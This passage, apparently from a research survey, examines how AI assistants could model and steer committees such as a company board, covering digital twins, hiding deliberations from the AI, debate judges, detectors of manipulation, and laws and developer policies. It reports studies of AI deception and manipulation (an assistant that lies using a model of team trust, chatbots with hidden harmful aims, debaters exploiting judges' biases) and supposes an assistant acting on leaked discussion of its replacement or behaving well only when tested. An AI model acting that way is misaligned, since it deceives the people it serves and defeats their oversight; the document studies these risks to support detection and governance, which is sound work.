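Stanford's simulated people are an example of partial withholding, though the aim is to protect privacy. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built a digital twin of each of 1,052 Americans from a two-hour interview. Other researchers have open access to the twins' combined answers to fixed tasks, such as a standard social survey, but must pass a review to ask individual twins new questions. The safeguards also include audits and agreements that rule out commercial use.

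This division would hinder someone looking for ways to steer a particular person. In the notation used earlier, they would need to estimate P(*y*\* | *m*, *h*) for untried messages *m* and that person's history *h*. A twin that answers any question would let them do this, but combined answers to fixed questions don't provide estimates for untried messages or for a single person.

The participants also had a say in how others would use their data. They knew that researchers had replaced their names but could not guarantee anonymity, and that future models might infer more about them than models could then. They can ask for their data to be removed during the first 25 years, and Park and colleagues promise to honour such requests as best they can. Directors whose assistant learns from old minutes may not have agreed to anything comparable. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*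 (2025) calls on policymakers and researchers to ensure that simulations of real people have suitable monitoring and consent mechanisms.

Access rules protect the 1,052 participants but do not stop anyone from simulating other people. Park and colleagues released the code for their twins, so a company needs only a small amount of its own data. After adjusting for how consistent the participants' own answers were, the researchers found that twins given a whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, were 85% accurate on a social survey. Accuracy was 79% when they deleted a random 80% of the interview, and 71% for twins given only demographic facts. A company that removed most of a director's remarks from the minutes might therefore lose only part of its ability to predict that director.

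A group profile might be a compromise between open and restricted access. In *Synonymix*, Chen and Kumar (2026) propose merging a collection of simulated people into one structure and drawing invented individuals from it. This could give researchers realistic variety without exposing any participant's life story. It would protect a committee less well, because someone who wants to steer the committee may need only the group profile. A merged profile of nine directors could reveal that one of them worries about cash flow, even if it hid which one.

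Other data on human behaviour is already public, including Twin-2K-500 and Psych-101, which covers over 130 classic psychology tasks. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum proposal for research on debates between AI systems, would use Psych-101 to train one system to exploit human biases and another to flag its attempts. Withholding the data would make both systems harder to train. The proposal reports no experiment, and its author doubts whether a program trained on such tasks could recognise manipulation in ordinary arguments. If detection is harder to learn than manipulation, publishing the data will help manipulators more than it helps people trying to detect them.

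### Discussions the system must ignore

Restricting access to a model of a committee's members does little to protect the committee if the AI system it oversees can listen to its meetings. In Direction 21 of their agenda, Critch and Krueger argue that such a committee should be able to discuss the system's performance unobserved. Secure rooms and computers are a first step, but a capable system might break in or infer what the members had said. Cryptographers face the same problem with human eavesdroppers, but AI developers design the potential eavesdropper, so they can also try to make it disregard what it overhears. Critch and Krueger compare this to an employee who accidentally learns which colleague wrote a bad review and continues to behave as professionally as before.

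Suppose the nine directors meet without their assistant to decide whether to replace it. They vote five to four to keep it, with the former regulator casting the deciding vote after much hesitation. They announce only that the contract will continue, but the chair's notes end up in a folder the assistant can read. An assistant that used the notes could start writing papers to please the former regulator. The extra constraint requires it to write the same papers it would have written if the vote had been unanimous.

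Let *D* be the private discussion, *S* the statement the committee gives the system, and *A* what the system then does. The constraint is that, for any statement *s* and any two discussions *d* and *d*′ that could lead to it,

P(*A* | *S* = *s*, *D* = *d*) = P(*A* | *S* = *s*, *D* = *d*′).

The discussion can still affect the system through the statement. If the directors decide to switch the assistant off and say so, it must comply. But once the statement is fixed, nothing else about the discussion is allowed to affect the system.

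Fairness research addresses a similar problem. A lender's program may be able to infer an applicant's sex from the application, but that information must not affect the decision. Critch and Krueger cite one method that finds the most useful decisions under a fairness rule, and another that corrects a program after training. A third traces the routes by which a characteristic affects a decision and blocks only the discriminatory ones. For a committee, the permitted route would be its official statement.

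Other ways the assistant could learn of the discussion may be hard to find. Directors considering replacing the assistant might ask a rival vendor for a price, and the assistant might see the email. If it must ignore every trace of the discussion, it may have to ignore messages it needs for its work. Critch and Krueger suggest that developers inspect the system for signs that it is deducing private information, and return it to an earlier version and repair it if they find any. This approach depends on tools that can reliably show what a system has inferred.

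If the constraint works, it could also create a false sense of security, because overseers who never see the system act on leaked discussions may assume there are no leaks. If a fault or an intruder later disables the constraint, the system could act on years of private information at once. Critch and Krueger therefore want the constraint in addition to ordinary security. A log of every file the system opens would also help, because it could reveal leaks that don't show in the system's behaviour.

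### Modelling a committee from its published reasons

Critch and Krueger admit that hiding a committee's discussions from an AI system conflicts with having the system model the committee in order to serve it. One possible compromise is for the system to learn only from the decisions and reasons the committee agrees to give it.

After each meeting, for example, the board could send its assistant a short statement of what it decided and why, without saying who argued for what. Suppose the statements show that the board refused three acquisitions because each would have pushed the company's debt above three times its annual earnings, and accepted one that brought debt to two and a half times earnings. If the board then asks for a list of haulage firms to buy and doesn't mention debt, the assistant can still leave out those that would require too much borrowing. It doesn't need to know that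 the finance director cares most about debt.

The assistant would also have less power to steer individual directors, because the statements would not show that the two newer directors follow the former regulator, or which director was close to changing sides.

The assistant could still steer the board as a whole. If management wanted a deal that broke the debt limit, the assistant could suggest paying part of the price a year later, which would keep debt below the limit in the figures the directors see. Publishing the board's reasons helps an honest adviser understand what the board cares about, but it also lets a dishonest one work out which tests a proposal has to pass.

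The stated reasons may also not be the real ones. A board that distrusts a seller might say only that the price was too high, and its assistant would then look for a cheaper deal with the same seller. A change of membership can also reveal what a member thinks. If the board's statements first mention pensions just after a new director joins, the assistant can guess who raised the subject. To protect new members from this, Critch and Krueger suggest adapting differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Differential privacy works best when each person has little effect on the result, but one director on a board of nine can decide the vote.

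The US rate-setting committee provides a rough guide to how much the compromise might reduce accuracy. Helm and Dassori's digital twins lost six percentage points of accuracy when each transcript became available only after five years. If a board's assistant lost no more than that, the compromise might be worth it. However, the rate-setters also reveal their individual views in public speeches, which most company directors do not.

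### Modelling the people who judge AI debates

Some methods for overseeing AI systems may need models of people's weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025) consider debate as a way to supervise systems whose work people can no longer judge efficiently, because one system can point out flaws in the other's answer. But this helps only if the judge can recognise a flaw when shown it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

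Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily a debater can exploit such errors. They had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, faulty logic, extra length or a strong first impression, choosing the right and wrong sides equally often. Each of 369 people then judged one debate, with a bonus for naming the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show that any one tactic worked by itself.

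Before recruiting anyone, Liu and colleagues tested the rewritten debates on six language models acting as simulated judges. They kept a debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way. This is a simple form of the search described earlier, and the debates it selected swayed people. They did not test any unscreened rewrites on people, so the experiment cannot show how much the screening helped.

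People can also make mistakes when they check an AI system's answer themselves. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants saw a language model's answers to questions in law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, then researched them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

*Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a research project, aims to build realistic models of human judges in order to evaluate and train AI systems through debate. Developers may need far more verdicts than people can provide, and a realistic model could show which forms of debate protect a judge from tricks. It would have to capture more than how often the judge is wrong. The author of *Can we trust the judge* suggests having judges rate each claim in a debate and calculating

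*d*′ = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A judge who accepts 84% of true claims and 50% of false ones has a *d*′ of about 1. So does one who accepts 50% of true claims and 16% of false ones. They are equally good at telling truth from falsehood, but the first is too trusting and the second too suspicious. They need different help, and a manipulator would approach them differently.

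An ordinary language model may be a poor substitute for a human judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy on scientific and technological questions from 41.3% to 57.6%. AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could have been chance. Both models started with far more correct answers than the people did, so they had less room to improve. Even so, a developer who tested a debate format only on such models could easily misjudge its effect on people.

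Fitting an AI judge to human judges would make it more useful for testing debaters but more dangerous for training them. Carro and colleagues describe earlier work in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The more closely the judge resembled a person, the more likely it is that such tricks would work on people. Developers could reduce the danger by training debaters on other feedback and leaving the model of human judges with an independent tester, as Critch and Krueger proposed for human models in general.

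Using several judges may reduce the need for a detailed model of any one of them. It also means that a debater has to win over people who may not share the same weaknesses. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of groups of people by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. But the debaters did not know what the judges believed, so the experiment did not test whether a group can withstand a debater with a model of each member.

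## Ways to detect steering

Limiting the information an AI assistant can access does not guarantee that it won't steer a board, so a company also needs a way to check. An auditor could read what the assistant writes, measure how the directors' opinions change, or test how the assistant responds to different instructions.

### What a test can look at

Reading the text is the easiest check. A language model can search thousands of papers for false claims, appeals to fear or invented deadlines. But the paper that won approval for the imaginary acquisition contained no false statements, and an auditor would have to know what it left out to see the problem. Messages that are harmless individually can also add up to steering. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, the AI members made many small adaptations, each sensible at the time, that together changed what their groups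 agreed on.

Measuring opinions before and after people read a paper picks up every kind of influence, including good influence. If the finance director's support for the deal rises from 40 to 70 out of 100, the paper may have revealed a cheaper loan or hidden the target company's worst year. The measurement can also miss steering. If the paper hides the bad year, a director who would have turned against the deal on learning about it shows no change of opinion.

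An auditor can also test the system's policy, meaning the rule that connects what it receives with what it produces. The auditor gives the assistant the same accounts twice, says once that management wants the acquisition and once that it doesn't, and compares the two papers. Let *F* be the facts, *G* the decision management wants and *A* the resulting paper. If management's wishes have no effect on the paper, then for any facts *f* and any two goals *g* and *g*′,

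P(*A* | *F* = *f*, *G* = *g*) = P(*A* | *F* = *f*, *G* = *g*′).

Critch and Krueger's condition for private discussions has the same form. The auditor can run hundreds of such pairs of papers overnight without involving the directors, and can vary the reader in the same way as the goal. But the test doesn't show whether a slanted paper would change anyone's vote. It also misses any slant that is present under every instruction. For example, an assistant that learned in training to seek approval might favour the deal in both papers. An assistant could also recognise the test and behave well only during it.

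### Manipulative cues and their effects

Akbulut and colleagues examined both text and opinions in their study of Gemini 3 Pro, with 3,590 participants in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or stated a preference between two invented food supplements. About a third then turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The others discussed the subject with the model, which argued for one side. In half of these conversations, the model had instructions to use manipulative cues. Participants then gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

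The researchers looked for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. A language model counted these cues in the policy conversations, the only ones where the researchers had checked its accuracy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the replying model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

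| Subject | Model compared with the cards | Effect of the instruction to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Changed more beliefs and led more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more existing beliefs, with no other significant difference |
| Health | Mixed: without the instruction, strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards | Reversed more beliefs |

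On public policy, then, more than tripling the number of manipulative replies produced no measurable gain in persuasion. People changed their beliefs less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where the model disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

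Results from one population may not hold for another. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in the United Kingdom or the United States. All the participants came from online crowd-working platforms, and probably few were company directors.

The cards were also one-sided, so the study measures what a conversation adds to their effect. It counts every change of belief, whether a cue or a sound argument caused it. Companies that set thresholds for manipulation need this kind of measurement, but Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that studying one-to-one conversations only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

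### Predicting how far a belief will move

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested detectors directly against changes in belief, using PUPPET, a collection of conversations in which 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Of the chatbot's six versions, two had a hidden aim that was harmful to the user, two had one that was helpful, and two had none. In each of the pairs with a hidden aim, one version had the user's profile and the other did not. A person who said they felt lonely might get a chatbot that secretly aimed to make them depend on it. Before and after the conversation, they rated the statement that AI can provide emotional support from 0 to 100.

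Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but many rose while others fell, so the net change was only 3.3 points. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

The researchers then scored the conversations with prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Three detectors of deception or manipulation had almost no correlation with the size of the change (0.007, 0.039 and −0.022). The only score with a significant correlation (0.137) was an overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was. The detectors may still find manipulative language, as their makers intended, but such language is neither necessary nor sufficient to change someone's mind.

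Asking a language model to predict the change worked better. Four models estimated each person's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Adding the person's profile clearly helped only DeepSeek, whose correlation rose to 0.42.

The predictions were still poor estimates of individual changes. GPT-4o was off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 points for a program that always predicted no change. The other three models did about as badly as that program or worse. Some of the correlation may come from the first ratings, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to move up. The models are therefore more useful for ranking conversations than for measuring the change in each one. If changes followed a bell curve, and a tool as good as GPT-4o flagged the tenth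 of conversations with the highest predicted change, about three in ten of those would belong in the top tenth, compared with one in ten if conversations were flagged at random.

A chatbot company could use such a predictor to warn users when a conversation has probably changed their views a lot. A manipulator could use the same predictor to choose between draft replies, much as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The manipulator's task differs somewhat, because it requires comparing possible replies to one person, whereas PUPPET tested predictions across different people and conversations. A warning tool could also flag honest conversations, because a clear explanation from an honest chatbot can produce a large change too.

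### Using deliberation as the standard

A warning tool would be more useful if it could distinguish good influence from bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI model's influence by comparing it with the effect of a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, and then survey them again. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which opinions are right, as long as they agree that deliberative polling is a legitimate way to change opinions.

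Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, fossil fuels, voting systems and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a set of proposals with their model, which had no instructions to persuade them. The rest talked to their model about travel.

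Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support in the conversations. This relationship was statistically significant for both the political and the chatbot proposals, and it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects.

However, opinions spread out after the conversations, while in the polls they had moved closer together. On a 0-to-10 scale, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 after the conversations and fell by 0.13 in the polls, although the rise was not quite significantly larger than in the travel group. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, and the conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have flattered people by agreeing with them, which citizens from the other party are less likely to do, but did not test this.

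The researchers warn against training models to match the polls. A model can produce the same change of opinion by a worse method, and a model that gave people better information than the poll did would score lower for it. Polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out subjects such as immigration. All the data come from the United States, and the idea of deliberation behind them comes from Western liberal democracy.

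The comparison also relies on averages, which can hide steering aimed at a few people or a few subjects. A model could follow the polls on 64 proposals and serve its maker's interests on the last one with little effect on the overall relationship. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large difference, particularly those that would profit the company behind the model.

### When the deliberation may be steered too

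A deliberative poll is a fair standard only if nobody has steered the deliberation. Its organisers choose the questions, the experts and the briefing material, which gives them many of the powers a chair has over a committee. Random sampling helps, and so does dividing people into many small groups, because a forceful speaker can then sway only one group. But every group reads the same briefing, so a slant in it would affect them all, just as a single assistant's summary could mislead all nine directors. Hewitt and colleagues accept that someone has to select this material and that no process is entirely free of bias.

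Of the 65 proposals, 34 come from a forum on chatbots that bears the name of Meta, which makes Llama. Nothing in the results suggests that the forum was slanted, but an organiser could test for slant directly by having two teams with opposing views each write a briefing, then randomly assigning one briefing to each group. If both sets of groups moved in the same direction, the result would be a reliable standard to compare the AI model against. If they moved as far apart as the AI model and the poll did, a difference between the model and the poll would mean very little.

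No poll exists on whether a particular company should buy a particular rival, so a board would have to use its own deliberation as the standard. But after reading the same assistant's papers for three years, the directors may have absorbed its habits, such as which risks to ask about first, so even a meeting held without the assistant could still reflect its influence. Experienced outsiders who had never used the assistant could read a plain paper and provide a comparison less affected by it, but they would be expensive and wouldn't know the company as the directors do.

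### Looking for steering in people's choices

Some steering leaves no text to inspect. For example, Dezfouli and colleagues pushed people towards one of two options just by timing real rewards. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose an audit for this kind of steering that uses only the record of people's choices and the rewards they received.

George and colleagues fitted neural networks with only four units each to people's behaviour in the same kinds of choice and key-pressing tasks that Dezfouli and colleagues used. The networks were small enough for the researchers to work out the fixed point, which is where a simulated person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening, for example if one option never paid. In the choice task, the fixed point after unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to 1.11 on a log-odds scale when an adversary controlled the rewards,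 which raised the chance of choosing a given option from about 44% to 75%. The fixed points after rewarded choices did not change significantly, so an auditor would need to look specifically at how people respond to unrewarded choices.

Under this proposal, an auditor of a real service would fit such a network to each user's history and flag users whose fixed points had drifted outside the normal range. But people's preferences also change without steering, so the auditor would need to know how much drift is normal. The evidence for the method comes from two simple tasks. The method also needs a long series of similar choices, and a director who votes eight times a year does not make enough of them.

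The audit is also dual use. About 36% of people resisted the adversary, and these people had almost no preference to begin with. More generally, a person's fixed point before the adversary acted correlated at −0.60 with how far the adversary could move them. A service could use this measure to identify its most susceptible users, either to protect them or to manipulate them.

### Showing people the tactics

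Detection may also help people protect themselves during a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents DISARM, an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative replies as they arrive. After the third reply, users see a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary counts the tactics used so far.

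In the trial, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging people who asked about money towards risky investments. On a scale from 0 to 100, their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. People who saw the labels also found the advice more biased and trusted the chatbot's intentions less.

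This is a large effect, but DISARM did not have to detect anything, because the chatbot planned its tactic and aim before writing each reply and the interface read the plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies (0.35 to 0.49 on a standard measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), and a language model barely agreed with either (0.01 to 0.11). The 78% therefore shows what warnings might achieve if someone could first detect the tactics. A vendor could give an auditor access to its assistant's plans, but a vendor that wanted to steer its clients probably would not.

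Everyone in the trial talked to a manipulative chatbot, so it did not test whether the same labels would make people reject good advice from an honest one. That matters because a real detector would raise false alarms. The labels also did not make most people critical of the chatbot. Participants went along with it in about 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. They disputed its advice about six times as often as they questioned its motives.

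On a board, the labels would help only with what each director can see, and would not reveal differences between the directors' private messages.

### What a test for committees would need

To find out whether an assistant steers a committee, a tester needs to know what the committee would have decided without it. Comparing decisions before and after the assistant arrives is weaker evidence, because other things change too. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both the danger of steering and the difficulty of measuring it this way. In the study, 25 teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, team members divided influence points among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The assistant was right 75% of the time for the first ten rounds. For the next fifteen,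 it decided when to lie using a model of how the team assigned its trust. When it lied, it backed the team's most accurate member so far, if that person was wrong.

The teams did worse in the later rounds. This comes close to the danger Critch and Krueger described, in which a program models how a group shares out influence and uses that model against the group. But every team met the honest assistant first, so tiredness or harder questions could account for some of the decline. The students also learned the right answer after each round and gave the assistant fewer points as it made more mistakes, whereas a board may wait years to find out whether an acquisition was a mistake.

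A tester also needs every version of every paper, every private message, a record of when each director received them, and the instructions management gave the assistant. Without these records, the tester might see that decisions had changed but could not tell whether the cause was a slanted summary, a well-timed telephone call or a better proposal. The tester could also use them to check whether the assistant had given different directors conflicting reasons.

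Getting enough decisions is the hardest requirement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate from 60% to 75%, a tester would need about 300 decisions, half of them made without the assistant. One board would take decades to make that many. A vendor could combine results from many boards, but this would show only the average effect, so an assistant that slanted papers for a few managers would probably go undetected.

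Individual opinions would accumulate faster than votes. For each decision, a coin toss could determine which directors receive the assistant's tailored paper and which receive a standard one, and all nine could privately record their opinions before they talk. That gives 72 opinions a year, so a board could collect 300 in just over four years. It would probably need more than 300, because one director's opinions tend to resemble each other. Directors might also reasonably object to reading different papers, and the method would miss any steering during the discussion.

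No published test appears to combine these three elements for a committee that meets regularly. Some experiments compare groups with and without an assistant. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* is one, but each of its groups made a single decision with a known right answer.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) is closer to what a board would need, because its groups had to make a choice with no right answer. In two studies, with 204 and 675 people, groups of three divided a charity budget. The second study included groups without a facilitator. The language model did not significantly improve agreement or make participation more equal, but people preferred having it. In some conditions it pushed the groups' decisions in a particular direction, and in those conditions people also reported more trust in the process. If a board checks on its assistant by asking directors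 whether they trust it, it could therefore get the most reassuring answers when the assistant is steering them.

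## Legal, company and committee rules on use

A test that detects an assistant steering a board is of little use unless some rule gives the directors grounds to object. Existing rules apply when someone models a deliberator, uses personal data to target a message, or manipulates the recipient. Committees also have protections that long predate AI.

### France's ban on modelling judges

The most direct limit on modelling deliberators is a French law of March 2019. It forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of "evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting" their professional practices, real or supposed. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine, according to *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025), an official review of how France publishes court rulings by a working group chaired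 by Daniel Ludet.

The law followed a dispute over asylum cases. In Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019), the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen recount that Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning specialist, published an analysis of French asylum rulings in 2016. It showed that some judges rejected almost every application and others rejected few, although cases reached them at random. Benesty also launched a free website, SupraLegem, where anyone could look for such differences. Judges objected that statistics naming individual judges would push them towards the average outcome.

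The stated purpose of the Assemblée nationale amendment containing the ban was to prevent the profiling and ranking of judges. One of SupraLegem's makers, writing as pommedeterresautee in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, says that a 2017 official report had raised concerns about targeting, personalised campaigns and "forum shopping" (choosing a court for its likely verdict). France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban in 2019, accepting that profiling could lead to pressure on judges and to forum shopping.

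The words "or effect" mean that a harmless purpose is no defence. But the ban covers only identity data, so a law firm may still predict a ruling from the facts, the type of case and the court. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, a language model given no information about a person predicted that person's answers almost as accurately as their digital twin did. If the same is true of judges, the ban reduces a forecaster's accuracy only a little. It does remove the ability to tell one judge from another, which people shopping for a court want.

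Langford and Madsen accept that protecting judges from unfounded attacks can be a legitimate aim under European human rights law. They argue that the French ban still violates freedom of expression because it is far too broad and the sentence it carries is too heavy. It covers academic statistics as well as commercial prediction, and perhaps even ordinary legal commentary that links a doctrine to a particular judge. They wonder whether their own research on French judges in international courts could get them arrested in France. A reader commenting under the article also objects that a party who asks for a biased judge to step down has to analyse how that judge behaves.

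The ban is also easiest to enforce where it is least needed to prevent steering. A scholar who publishes a comparison of judges is easy to find and may be exposing a real injustice, while a law firm that privately runs the same comparison to plan a hearing leaves no public trace.

The largest French judges' union, the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), is also dissatisfied with the ban. It complains that people can still build statistical models from judges' names despite the criminal offence. It adds that such models may label a presiding judge lenient or severe when the rulings came from a panel whose membership changes at almost every hearing. The same problem arose with the safety panel, where nobody could tell from the outcome alone who had influenced it. The union wants courts to remove the names of judges and clerks from all published rulings.

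Ludet's working group agreed almost unanimously and proposed hiding judges' names from the public while giving legal publishers and other professional users fuller versions under licence. The government put the proposal into a criminal justice bill in 2026, but the National Assembly took it out. Houlié (2026) argued in *Amendement n° 6* that removing the names would make rulings harder to understand and case law harder to analyse. Bergantz, Margueritte and Vérien (2026), who all supported the proposal, report in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* that negotiators from both houses left it out of their compromise that July. French rulings therefore still normally name the judges, and the law still forbids using the names for prediction.

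Few other deliberators have similar protection. Legal Futures reports that French lawyers asked for it too (*French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”*). Ludet's working group reports that no rules in the United States restrict the reuse of court rulings, and that firms there sell profiles of individual judges. Spain limits modelling by publishing many rulings free in a format that is hard to analyse automatically, and by supplying usable files only to certain publishers under contract.

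### Rules on targeting

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers everyone, but it regulates profiling instead of banning it. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life, such as their preferences or behaviour. A digital twin of the finance director would count as profiling. Whoever builds it needs a legal basis, and a private company would usually claim a "legitimate interest". That basis fails if the director's interests or rights outweigh the company's interest.

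These duties may still apply after names are deleted. Ludet's working group explains that data remain personal if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. On a board of nine, for example, everybody could recognise the director who always asks about cash flow, even without a name.

The GDPR has a stricter rule for decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Steering avoids this rule because the software selects only what the directors read, and the directors make the decision themselves.

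The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, goes further. Online political advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as religion or political opinions, even with consent. It covers messages designed to influence elections, referendums, and legislative or regulatory processes.

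Limits on targeting people with their personal data can protect privacy without doing much to weaken persuasion. In the large British trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal data added so little that a chatbot operating within every such limit would have kept most of its persuasive effect. The limits may matter more when someone with very detailed records wants to change one particular vote on a small committee.

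### Rules against manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a breach, an authority must meet several demanding requirements, as the imaginary board paper shows.

| What Article 5 requires | The board paper |
|---|---|
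| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful if the paper only puts cash flow first; more likely if it hides the target company's worst year |
| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing an informed decision | Possible if the directors needed the missing fact |
| A decision that the person or group would not otherwise have taken | Requires knowing how they would have voted on a fair paper |
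| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to them or to others | Possible if the acquisition would ruin the company |

The ban mentions groups as well as individuals, so it can cover a committee. It can also apply even if no one intended the harm. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system may fall under the ban even if it picked up manipulative techniques in training. An assistant that learned to mislead directors because its vendor rewarded it for winning approval could therefore be banned in principle.

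The hardest part is probably showing that the decision would have been different. A tester would need hundreds of decisions to measure an assistant's effect on approvals, but a complaint about an acquisition concerns only one. Emails in which managers asked the assistant to hide a bad year would be much better evidence than statistics. A paper that wins approval through tailored emphasis might leave no such evidence. The Act's preamble also says that lawful, common commercial practices such as advertising are not manipulative in themselves.

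The Act separately treats some AI systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. High-risk systems include those that help a court to research facts and law or apply the law to a case. This category does not cover a litigant's simulation of the judge to predict what will persuade them, because the court does not use it. Systems intended to influence how people vote in elections or referendums are also high-risk, but this does not extend to board votes. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

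The main federal tool against commercial manipulation in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which is much older than AI and bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Two recent state laws address AI directly, but neither was written for cases such as a board approving a bad acquisition after reading a slanted paper. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developing or deploying AI systems with the aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. A California law of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as attacks with biological weapons and systems that escape their developer's control.

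### What AI developers promise

Developers' policies differ in what triggers them. A capability threshold concerns what a model could do, a usage policy what customers may do with it, and a behaviour policy how the model should act.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a capability threshold for manipulation, which King describes as an exploratory addition. The threshold is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct interactions, in ways that could lead to severe harm. This wording fits a board paper less well than a chatbot that talks to millions of people, because directors receive the model's work through managers and the harm may be limited to one company.

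OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks. The beta version of its framework had listed persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a "sharper focus" on specific risks, which no longer included persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves tracking for capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and few committees could cause that much damage with one decision.

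OpenAI said its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. According to I-Com's *OpenAI*, the company would also rely on terms of service that restrict campaigning and lobbying, and look for violations after release. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

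In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the removal of persuasion the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had considered its inclusion a strength of the first version because other developers' frameworks left it out. The change removes a test before release, which matters because monitoring can catch a customer who asks for a thousand fake voters, but a request to make a board paper more convincing looks like ordinary office work.

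Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mainly covers the model's own behaviour. Claude may try to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. Different standards apply to a persuasive essay that a user requests, because Claude is not sincerely asserting its content. A manager can therefore normally ask Claude for the strongest case for an acquisition, unless the result would be deceptive or harmful.

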